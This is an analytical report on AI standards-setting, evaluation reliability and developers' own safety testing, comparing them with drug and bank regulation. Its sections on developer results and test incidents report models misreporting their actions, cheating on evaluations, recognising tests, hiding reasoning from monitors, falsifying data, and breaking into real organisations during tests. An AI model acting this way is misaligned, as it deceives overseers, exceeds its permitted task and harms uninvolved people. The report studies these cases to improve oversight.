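
Most formal technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where national delegations negotiate a text until they reach consensus. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi draw on interviews with 50 AI standards experts and report that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop.

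CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write the AI Act's harmonised standards, are slower. A European Parliament committee heard in March 2026 that the average standard takes eight years. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) later put the average at 6.1 years, from the European Commission's request to the standard's citation in the EU's Official Journal. Drafting took 3.1 years for standards that the European bodies wrote themselves and 4.4 years for those based on ISO and IEC work, so starting from an international text doesn't seem to save time.

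A slow standard can delay the law that depends on it, as happened with the EU's AI Act. In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the European Commission asked standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the bodies missed their first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready.

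The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. That was three years and five months after the request, well under the European average. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard, covering how a provider governs, documents and controls its work over a system's life. This process standard was probably one of the easier ones to write, since companies in other industries have had quality management systems for decades.

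The rest are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, went out to national members for comment in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft reached that stage more than eight months late, and its publication is planned for January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on keeping logs, reached the same stage over fifteen months late and is expected to be published in May 2027. The committee responsible has published 18 standards, including competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

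CEN and CENELEC have already tried to speed up their work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the final formal vote if the earlier round of comments and voting goes well. The drafters then deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first version is published with known objections unanswered. That may be tolerable in a standard on record-keeping, but it would be harder to accept in one that decided whether a company could release a model.

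None of these texts specifically covers frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the Code of Practice first. Only a harmonised standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance, so signatories of the Code lack that protection in the meantime. If the Commission made its request in January 2027 and the standards bodies matched the pace of EN 18286, the standard would take effect around June 2030, or in early 2033 at the average pace.

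In October 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting the average time to set a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) lists the proposed measures: clearer deadlines, use of interim texts to show compliance, wider use of specifications from outside bodies, and "common specifications" as a fallback when a standard is late. Parliament and the member states still have to agree. The interim texts and outside specifications may matter more for AI than the four-year target, because four years is longer than the time from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

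### What the interviewees thought standards bodies could do

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees credited the standards bodies with a strong reputation among governments and industry, careful procedures and wide membership. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Some of its work is in use, including ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. But the interviewees called this an exception and said few companies adopt international AI standards.

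Standards bodies such as ISO and IEC seem to struggle with new technology for several reasons. A standard needs consensus, and specialists don't yet agree on how to measure much of what advanced models do. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, which is as long as the fastest ISO standard takes. Efforts to include more people have also slowed the work, because new members reopen nearly settled questions. ISO and IEC have fast-track procedures, but these are still slow compared with AI development and give outsiders less chance to catch a text that favours the company behind it.

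Some large technology companies pay people to work on standards full time, but interviewees said that others, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards work. A railway needs a common gauge, but an AI model works without a safety standard, so its developer has little commercial reason to attend. A committee without such developers will have trouble anticipating the next model, because they know the most about it.

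Interviewees also doubted that a certificate for a language model would stay meaningful for long, since companies keep changing their models. Some thought certifying the organisation would make more sense.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should work on "trailing-edge" issues, meaning established problems and the procedures for managing them, while newer and quicker institutions handle "leading-edge" ones, such as methods for testing the latest models. A standard that gives the dimensions and required strength of a shipping container is enough to build and test one. A standard for frontier models could instead require a test of cyber ability and leave the description of the test to a more detailed specification, revised far more often. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that industry consortia and government AI institutes could write these specifications, though they found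 the institutes' ties to the standards bodies weak.

The study examined fairness in language models and doesn't claim that its results apply everywhere. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise because countries disagree about what it means. One interviewee noted that a rule of thumb used in American discrimination cases would be illegal to apply in the UK. There is no comparable disagreement about whether a model should hack into hospital systems. The findings about speed probably carry over better, because they concern standards bodies' procedures, which a committee on cyberattacks would also have to follow.

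### How fast models use up a test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles in which a model has to work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, which it uses to compare models on equal terms.

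A similar change happened in mathematics over a longer period. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. According to QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the top for the test to distinguish them. The first score used the original 50 problems, and the second used a corrected set of 43. The corrections may explain a little of the rise, but hardly most of it.

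Suppose a committee had begun a standard in July 2025, with a limit based on Tier 4 or something like it:

| Process | Time needed | Standard ready |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, shortest | 18 months | January 2027 |
| ISO, longest | 36 months | July 2028 |
| CEN-CENELEC drafting, own text | 3.1 years | August 2028 |
| CEN-CENELEC drafting, from ISO or IEC work | 4.4 years | Late 2029 |
| EU, from request to citation | 6.1 years | August 2031 |

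Even the quickest committee would have finished about four months after the test had stopped being useful for comparing the best models.

This comparison is a little unfair to standards, though. Benchmark designers want to track progress, so a test on which every model scores 98% is no longer useful to them. A safety limit is meant to catch models that exceed it. If a standard barred models from breaking into a practice network in more than 10% of runs, and the next model did so in 90%, the limit would have worked as intended. But the committee would have chosen 10% when models scored close to zero, with little evidence about where real danger began. And once every new model exceeded the limit, the test could no longer show which of them was most dangerous or whether the next one was worse.

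Puzzles and mathematics are also different from weapons. Zero Energy, a UK AISI network, is a closer case. The institute had expected every model to fail on it that year, but the Astra models got through, with a head start from a setup error. If specialists who test frontier models for a living can't predict results a year ahead, a committee that meets a few times a year is unlikely to do better.

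### One model, several scores

A model can get very different scores on the same test depending on its harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long task.

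Both scores are valid. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with a competitor's model. The other harness is probably better for finding out what a capable user could do with Astra, because such a user can also choose good software. If a law had set a limit of 80%, Astra would have passed with one harness and failed with the other.

How testers count results can matter even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

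The estimate is lower if cheated runs count as failures than if they count as successes. The right choice depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that wants a model to do honest engineering work should count cheating as failure. For someone worried about cyberattacks, the cheating may be evidence of a dangerous skill, since it can involve finding a way around a test's controls. But it doesn't show that the model could have done the task without cheating.

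Some tests are also faulty. OpenAI's audits found many bad tasks in two coding benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs and an automatic check decides whether each fix works. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct answers. At least 16% of the whole benchmark, or about 82 tasks, is therefore faulty. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This makes models look stronger than they are, while the faulty checks make them look weaker, so it is hard to correct for both. Epoch's revision of its own FrontierMath benchmark addressed errors in 42% of problems across all tiers.

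Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

All this weakens the case for putting a fixed number in a law. A limit of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, or 40 hours on METR's scale, describes a level of ability only if the law also specifies how to run the test and count the results. Even that isn't enough if the tasks are faulty. A regulator that had adopted SWE-bench Verified as a measure of dangerous coding ability would have underestimated some models because of bad checks, and a legislature might have needed months to correct the standard.

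But the same evidence makes any figure that a developer produces by its own method less trustworthy. Suppose Halden promised to stop if its new model's time horizon exceeded 40 hours, then reported 11.3 hours. That figure could be accurate, but Halden might have chosen the only way of counting that let it continue. Outsiders could check this only if Halden published the other two figures or gave them the logs. Developers can replace a faulty test faster than a government can, but they can also replace a test because they dislike its result.

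Even the Frontier Model Forum calls the measurement of AI safety relatively immature and says that researchers have little consensus to draw on. It recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task, so that a result doesn't depend on one wording. Using more than one harness would help in the same way. ARC Prize's two figures for Astra are more informative together than alone, because one supports a fair comparison and the other gives a better idea of the most the model can do. A rule could require both kinds of figure, since no single set-up is right for every purpose.

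### Which rules last

Specific rules usually go out of date sooner than general ones. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for voluntary standards from private bodies partly because those bodies can respond quickly to new technology. They accept that detailed specifications give developers clearer guidance but are "more prone to obsolescence". Before the AI Act was final, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that precise standards are hard to write for a technology as new and complex as AI.

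| Rule | Example | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Assess every new model before release | Harm that happens before release |
| Reporting | Publish every run, the harness and the way of counting | New ways of running models |
| General method | Try to draw out all the ability a likely attacker could | Little, but people must keep deciding what it requires |
| Detailed method | Use this network, these tools and this many hours | Better tools, or a model that beats the network |
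| Score limit | Below 10% on a named test | Leaked answers, faulty tasks, or a poor guess about danger |
| Compute limit | More than 10^26 operations | More efficient training |

A limit on training compute becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. Two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, an equally capable one would need only about 1.1 × 10^25, and the state laws would no longer cover it. Unlike test scores, compute limits can be applied before training has finished, and a model can't affect the result by behaving differently in a test. They seem reasonable for deciding which developers must carry out tests, provided that someone keeps updating them, but they are a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

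General duties last much longer. In 2023, a company could have followed a rule to assess each model and publish the results, and it could follow the same rule now. But even process rules go out of date when they are specific. California's definition of a critical safety incident may have failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in less than ten months after the law was signed, and Anthropic's three-month testing interval lasted about a year. So how much a rule's writers had to guess about future models is a better guide to how long it will last than whether it sets a process or an outcome.

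Rules that last also tend to leave a lot undecided. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", wording that will apply in 2030 as well as it does in 2026. The requirement is useful only if someone specifies the current state of the art, and if nobody else does, the developer will. Such a rule needs a more detailed document beneath it that changes often. Roberts and Ziosi recommend roughly this division of labour, and the newer institutions have shown that they can write such documents quickly. The three American agencies published their practices for controlling agents during tests about three months after the Hugging Face break-in. They were able to move this quickly largely because the document was voluntary and they needed no international consensus.

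Legislatures can also act quickly. California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another a year later, which is less time than the fastest ISO standard takes. The state moved this fast partly by leaving the thresholds and tests to developers. The EU's law began as a proposal in 2021 and won't apply in full until August 2028. Mueller and Yoo find private standards more adaptable than government regulation, but in these examples the amount of detail in a rule seems to matter at least as much as who writes it.

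They are also optimistic because private standards succeeded for the internet and mobile networks. Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies had to agree on those standards for their products to work together. Safety standards mostly protect other people, so a company gains less by adopting them. Developers might therefore ignore a safety standard even if a private body revised it every six months.

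### What would settle the disagreement

Researchers could test how well advance limits work by applying them to models that have already been released. They could take the dangerous capability tests that existed in early 2025, ask experts who haven't seen later results to set a limit on each, and run the tests on the models released since. They would then check whether the limits picked out the same models as the later, much deeper assessments. GPT-6 Astra should exceed the cyber limit, for instance, because OpenAI eventually judged it Critical. It would also count against the limits if they stopped many models that later assessments found to be no great danger. Developers would have to give the researchers access to older models, and the experts would find it hard to set aside what they already know about 2026.

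A second experiment would show whether a written method is precise enough to support a limit. Several laboratories would test Halden 5 separately, using the same instructions. A 10% limit would give the same verdict everywhere if they found success rates between 4% and 7%, but if the rates ranged from 3% to 40%, the verdict would depend mostly on which laboratory ran the test. The developer should also take part, since that would show whether its figures were consistently lower than everyone else's.

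The EU may soon produce evidence on how well developers can forecast the risks of their models. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal, discussed by the Commission and signatories of the Code of Practice, that developers estimate when their future systems may exceed the highest tier of systemic risk. Regulators could compare these estimates with what happened. If developers could usually predict a dangerous ability eighteen months ahead, a committee could start writing a standard in time for the model that needed it. If they were often wrong by a year or more, even the fastest ISO process would be too slow to set score limits, and regulators would do better to fix the duties in advance and set any limits after seeing the models.

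## How reliable developers' own results have been

Even if regulators wait to see a model before they set a limit, someone has to measure it, and at present developers do most of this measurement. A result can be wrong, a test can be missing, or the developer can get a correct result and release the model despite it. These three failures need different remedies, and evidence of one is little help in judging the others.

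### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of safety problems found in its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, whose names have not been made public.

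OpenAI's decision to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns is probably the best single piece of evidence for relying on developers' tests. No law required the company to hold the model back, and the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, didn't follow until November. Customers would have noticed at least one improvement in GPT-6.1. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would persist past its limits.

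It is still only one case, and outsiders are much more likely to hear about a cancelled release than about a release that went ahead after a bad result. The timing may also have influenced the decision. Eight days earlier, another OpenAI model had got around the restrictions on a training run, and the company was already under heavy scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar". Without knowing the scores or the bar, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would make the same decision under less scrutiny.

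### The Critical rating

OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber ability also counts in favour of developers' tests. In the browser test, the company's experts supervised the model but could not give it hints. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so the result was partly wrong. A company that wanted a lower rating could have discarded the result, but OpenAI had Astra adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

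Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reached a less alarming result. Its FrontierCyber test, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, uses real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets, so on Irregular's evidence alone Astra might have stayed below the threshold. The results may differ partly because OpenAI had let the model work for more than a day with up to 64 subagents (helper copies working in parallel).

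OpenAI changed its practices in response to the finding. On 7 August, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level, it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. OpenAI still released Astra despite the rating, which may have been less hard to admit than it seems, because a model that can break into a hardened browser appeals to companies that defend browsers.

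### What outside testers added

OpenAI let several outside organisations test Astra before release and summarised their findings in its system card. Some of the results differ a good deal from the company's own:

| Subject | OpenAI's own result for Astra | Outside result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks outside the task | None on planted targets | UK AISI: in 60 of 499 simulated runs |
| Cyber ability | Broke into a hardened browser and operating system | Irregular: 86 of 226 challenges, no fully hardened target |
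| Refusing dangerous biology requests | Safe answers to 99.8% of severe and 97.0% of dual-use requests | SecureBio: refused 82.9% of requests it thought the model should refuse |
| Deception | About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of false reports in coding | Apollo Research: false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |

The first row matters most because the two tests rank the models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test with planted targets, GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than Astra. UK AISI's test simulated a hard cyber exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra sometimes responded by tampering with software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). It often asked for permission first, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

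AISI published its full evaluation on 28 September and concluded that Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure in OpenAI's card is 60 of 499, or 12%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large between samples of that size, so AISI had probably changed the test or how it counted the attacks.

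Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI had trained Astra not to cheat or take unauthorised actions, and that training may have carried over to targets planted in a test but not to the wider internet. Astra is also better at attacking than Sol, so it may have completed attacks that Sol would have started but failed to finish. When the institute's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs, so its attack rate seems to depend heavily on how clearly the instructions state the limits.

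Astra may also have detected that the environment was simulated. Its written reasoning often raised the possibility that it might be, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the institute's result is much weaker evidence about real targets. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting against it.

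OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome finding on the day of release, but it left the finding out of the seven-point summary at the top of the card. The summary covered the test on which Astra did well, and in it OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". The comparison with Sol on the institute's test came out 25 days after the release.

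The biology results differ for a simpler reason. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, wrote its own list of requests that a model should refuse, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of them. OpenAI also counted safe answers, which need not be refusals. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests on SecureBio's list, up from 66.2% for Sol, and answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The share of worrying requests that got through was therefore about 17% by SecureBio's measure, compared with 3% by OpenAI's. Neither figure is wrong, and they differ largely because of who wrote the list.

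Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, 41% of Astra's samples at one setting, and 51% at a higher one, included a statement that it might be in a test. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

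Outside testers can also compare rival companies' models on the same tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the institute's results on expert-level cyber tasks: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Readers could not have worked out that ranking from the companies' own system cards, because each company chooses its own tasks.

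Outside checks are not yet good enough to replace the developer's own tests. UK AISI ran out of time to test whether Astra, working as an agent, could get past the systems that monitor it. In the institute's long cyber simulations, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, which would hamper any outsider relying on them. The developer had the full reasoning and could keep testing for as long as it liked.

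### When a developer's models do the grading

Developers now run more tests than people can review, so they often have one model grade another. To estimate how Astra would behave at work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce the next step. An automated monitor rated each step for misconduct and found 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged whether the simulation was realistic. Shown the original and simulated versions side by side, it mistook Astra's simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

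The fall from 73 to 34 is too large to be chance, but the monitor may not have been equally good at catching misconduct by both models. It relied on the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), and OpenAI found elsewhere in the same card that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Part of the fall could therefore be misconduct that the monitor missed. OpenAI advises readers to consider the result alongside the limits of its monitoring, but it doesn't estimate how much of the fall those limits might explain.

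People could read all 107 flagged cases by hand in a few days, but that would reveal only false alarms. To look for missed cases, they would have to sample the unflagged ones. Suppose the monitor missed as many serious cases as it caught, so that 34 remain among roughly 54,000 unflagged transcripts. A reviewer would need to read about 4,800 of those transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes each, that would take 800 hours, which is feasible for a large company but not for an outside tester with three days.

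Anthropic has a similar difficulty with its index of research automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings. The ratings could be too high or too low, and a model might overrate a related model's work or miss how much a human had contributed. The trend is also doubtful if the grader changed between February and August. A regulator using such an index would need people to rate a sample of the same work and the old grader to rate the new work.

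The objection that developers grade their own models is weaker when the answer is easy to verify. On the hardest cyber tests, a model succeeds only if it retrieves a hidden piece of text from the target, so it matters little who built the checker. Judgements about deception, or about who led a project, can't be verified this way.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, models went outside their assigned tests and acted against uninvolved organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. On 20 September, an OpenAI model that should have been offline during training reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor issued an alert after 15 minutes but the run continued for roughly two and a half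 hours. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models until it had better protections.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that on 4 August two independent testing organisations disclosed further cases in their own tests. One of them, UK AISI, ran a single cyber exercise 122 times with several models and found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two.

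The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose and had switched off the developers' classifiers. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions, and his criticism seems fair.

These incidents are the strongest evidence in this section for common rules on testing. Within a few months, two rival developers and a government institute all failed to contain their tests, so the failures can't all be blamed on one careless company. The people harmed were outsiders who had never agreed to the risk. In August OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to the organisations that test its models, and in October three US agencies published voluntary practices for everyone.

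Poor containment can also make a test result unreliable, because the model may find answers outside the exercise. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so cheating has probably affected developers' cyber scores too. OpenAI now runs one of its main cyber benchmarks offline, partly to prevent this.

### What a system card leaves for the reader to work out

A reader can check a developer's result only if the developer reports how it was measured, and existing reporting formats don't make this easy. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard way to report evaluations, examines four of these formats. Model cards, the most familiar, have no set way to link each ability to the benchmark, prompts and scoring used to measure it, and no dedicated place for safety tests. A second format describes a whole service, which may combine several models, and the other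 two describe datasets and benchmarks.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathers published results from many sources into one format. The collection includes only results that someone has contributed or that its software has collected, so it is incomplete. It doesn't include judgements about whether a score is good enough for safety, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

How much a common format would help depends on how complete the cards already are, and parts of them are quite thorough. For each of the four tests that OpenAI used to decide whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon, it gives the number of questions, the human performance behind the threshold, and two scores:

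| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The third row shows why both scores are useful. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and declined to give full answers to another 16. It would fall well below the threshold if refusals were counted as wrong, but above it if they were counted as correct. OpenAI used the second, more cautious count, so Astra passed three thresholds instead of two. Publishing only the raw score would have been truthful but would have left a very different impression.

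OpenAI gives less detail about its expert-led cyber tests. It withholds the product names, detailed configurations and attack methods, which is reasonable because the flaws may not have fixes yet. But it also omits the number of attempts, which would help readers judge how reliably Astra succeeds without helping attackers.

One company's system card can't show how developers report in general. A proper study would take every system card published over a year by, for example, the ten largest developers, and have two people check each dangerous-capability test against a fixed list: sample size, number of attempts, threshold, human comparison, treatment of refusals, and whether safeguards were on. It would need to count details withheld for good reason separately from omissions that protect nobody.

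### Which failings a standard could cure

A standard could prevent many wrong results, for instance by requiring developers to report both ways of counting refusals and to state how much computing the model was allowed to use. AISI has found that raising the usual limit on computing changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to advance. A second tester who repeated a few important tests would catch other errors. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a software label revealed to some interim models that each question had only one right answer. OpenAI noticed this by reading transcripts and retired the test, but a less careful developer might not have read them.

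No reporting rule can stop a model from recognising a test, whether the developer or an outsider runs it.

Missing tests are harder to legislate for. OpenAI built its test with planted targets after the Hugging Face break-in, and UK AISI built its supply-chain test after similar attacks on real software projects. A standard could shorten the delay between incident and test by requiring every developer to test for a behaviour within, say, 60 days of any serious incident in the industry. It could apply the same deadline to behaviours that a developer's own staff notice. OpenAI concedes that none of its published measurements show how often its agents contact other agents working for the same user, although it had seen them do this in internal testing. No list of required tests would cover dangers that nobody has seen yet, so the developer's freedom to invent new tests is an advantage there.

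A binding standard should work best against the third failing, since a company can't ignore a limit that someone else enforces. This failing is also the hardest to identify from outside. The finding that Astra's reasoning reveals less illustrates the difficulty. UK AISI supported that finding with a related result. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that some of those problems might have been in the training data. OpenAI accepted that its models were becoming harder to monitor but released Astra because it seemed better behaved overall.

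That may have been a sensible decision. But OpenAI also wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, and the card doesn't give the limit. OpenAI could therefore set it at whatever level the next model reaches. Even a process standard would help if it required the developer to write down the limit before testing and publicly explain any decision to exceed it. A government that set the limit itself would face the difficulties of choosing a number in advance.

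### What would show how far to trust the results

The most useful missing evidence is a list of the models that failed. A regulator could ask each developer for the results and release decision for every model that reached final testing, including those it never released. Suppose the records covered 40 models, 12 of which had missed one of their developer's own limits. If developers had held back or repaired ten of the 12, the case of GPT-6.1 would look typical. If they had released nine unchanged, it would look like an exception, and the argument for binding limits would be much stronger.

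Regulators could look for bias by comparing developers' results with those of outside testers. For each comparison, the developer would file its figure for a dangerous ability before an outside tester reported on the same version of the model, using the same instructions. If the differences were honest mistakes, the developer's figure should be higher about as often as it is lower. With unbiased testers, there is only about a 2% chance that the developer's figure would be lower in 15 or more of 20 pairs, so such a result would suggest bias. The outside tester would need the same access and time as the developer, or its own figures would be too low and would hide the bias.

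OpenAI could also check its forecast of Astra's behaviour against what happened. It predicted about half as many serious cases as with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it has since monitored Astra's use inside and outside the company. It could publish the actual rates for comparable work, along with a sample graded by people. If serious misconduct fell by half in real use, there would be more reason to trust OpenAI's simulated tests than there is now. A much smaller fall would suggest that Astra had behaved better in the simulation than in real use, or that the monitor had missed more of what it did.

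## What drugs, banking, cars and pollution audits show

In some older industries, researchers have been able to set companies' own figures beside independent ones, which AI regulators can so far do only in a few cases. Drugs, banking, cars and factory pollution all combine a public standard with measurements that companies make or pay for, but they divide the work differently:

| Industry | Who sets the limit | Who measures | Who checks |
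|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | The agency, separately for each drug | The maker, in trials under official rules | The agency reviews the data and inspects some trial sites |
| Bank capital | Regulators, through a common formula | The bank, with its own risk models | Supervisors approve and review the models |
| Car emissions | Legislators and regulators | Mostly the maker, in an official test | Regulators retest some cars |
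| Factory pollution in Gujarat, India | Government | An auditor whom the factory hires | The state regulator, with few repeat measurements |

None of these standards ended the measurement of individual products, though the rules for generic drugs come fairly close.

### Drugs

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it on people. Since 1962 the law has required substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works, and the company runs and pays for these studies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees the plan before the first human trial and can stop the trial. Early trials look for a tolerable dose in a small group. The final trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company chooses the main outcome and the statistical analysis in advance, and afterwards gives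 the FDA data on individual patients, which the agency's statisticians can reanalyse.

Most of these rules are method standards. No law sets a single cure rate or side-effect rate for all drugs, and the FDA weighs benefit against harm for each one. A cancer drug may have side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

The agency also sees the trials that failed. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published versions in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published all but one of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as not positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded. Readers of system cards are in a similar position, because they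 read about the models that developers chose to release.

Generic drugs are the main exception to the rule that each product needs its own full trials. The maker of a generic has to show that the drug delivers its active ingredient into the blood much as the original does. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's must lie between 80% and 125%. This test still measures the new product, but it is much smaller than a full trial, and it works because both drugs contain the same molecule. The nearest equivalent in AI is comparing a new model's benchmark scores with an older one's, but two models with similar scores can behave quite differently.

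The comparison between drugs and AI is weaker after approval. A drug stays the same, and its maker needs permission for important changes. Developers keep changing a model's tools and safeguards, and users find new ways to get more out of a model that hasn't changed. Attackers try to defeat a model's safeguards, while patients don't try to defeat the result of a trial. Drug regulation is also slow. A standard FDA review takes about ten months after years of trials, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart.

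Even this system misses rare harms. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval. AI regulators who copied only the trials would leave out this later reporting, which is an important part of the system.

### Bank capital

Banks lend mostly other people's money. Regulators make them fund part of each loan with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Under the simpler official method, a bank in Germany counted an unsecured €100 loan to a company at full value and needed 8% of that, or €8, in capital. Because this method treated sound and shaky companies alike, banks had a reason to prefer lending to the shaky ones, which pay more interest.

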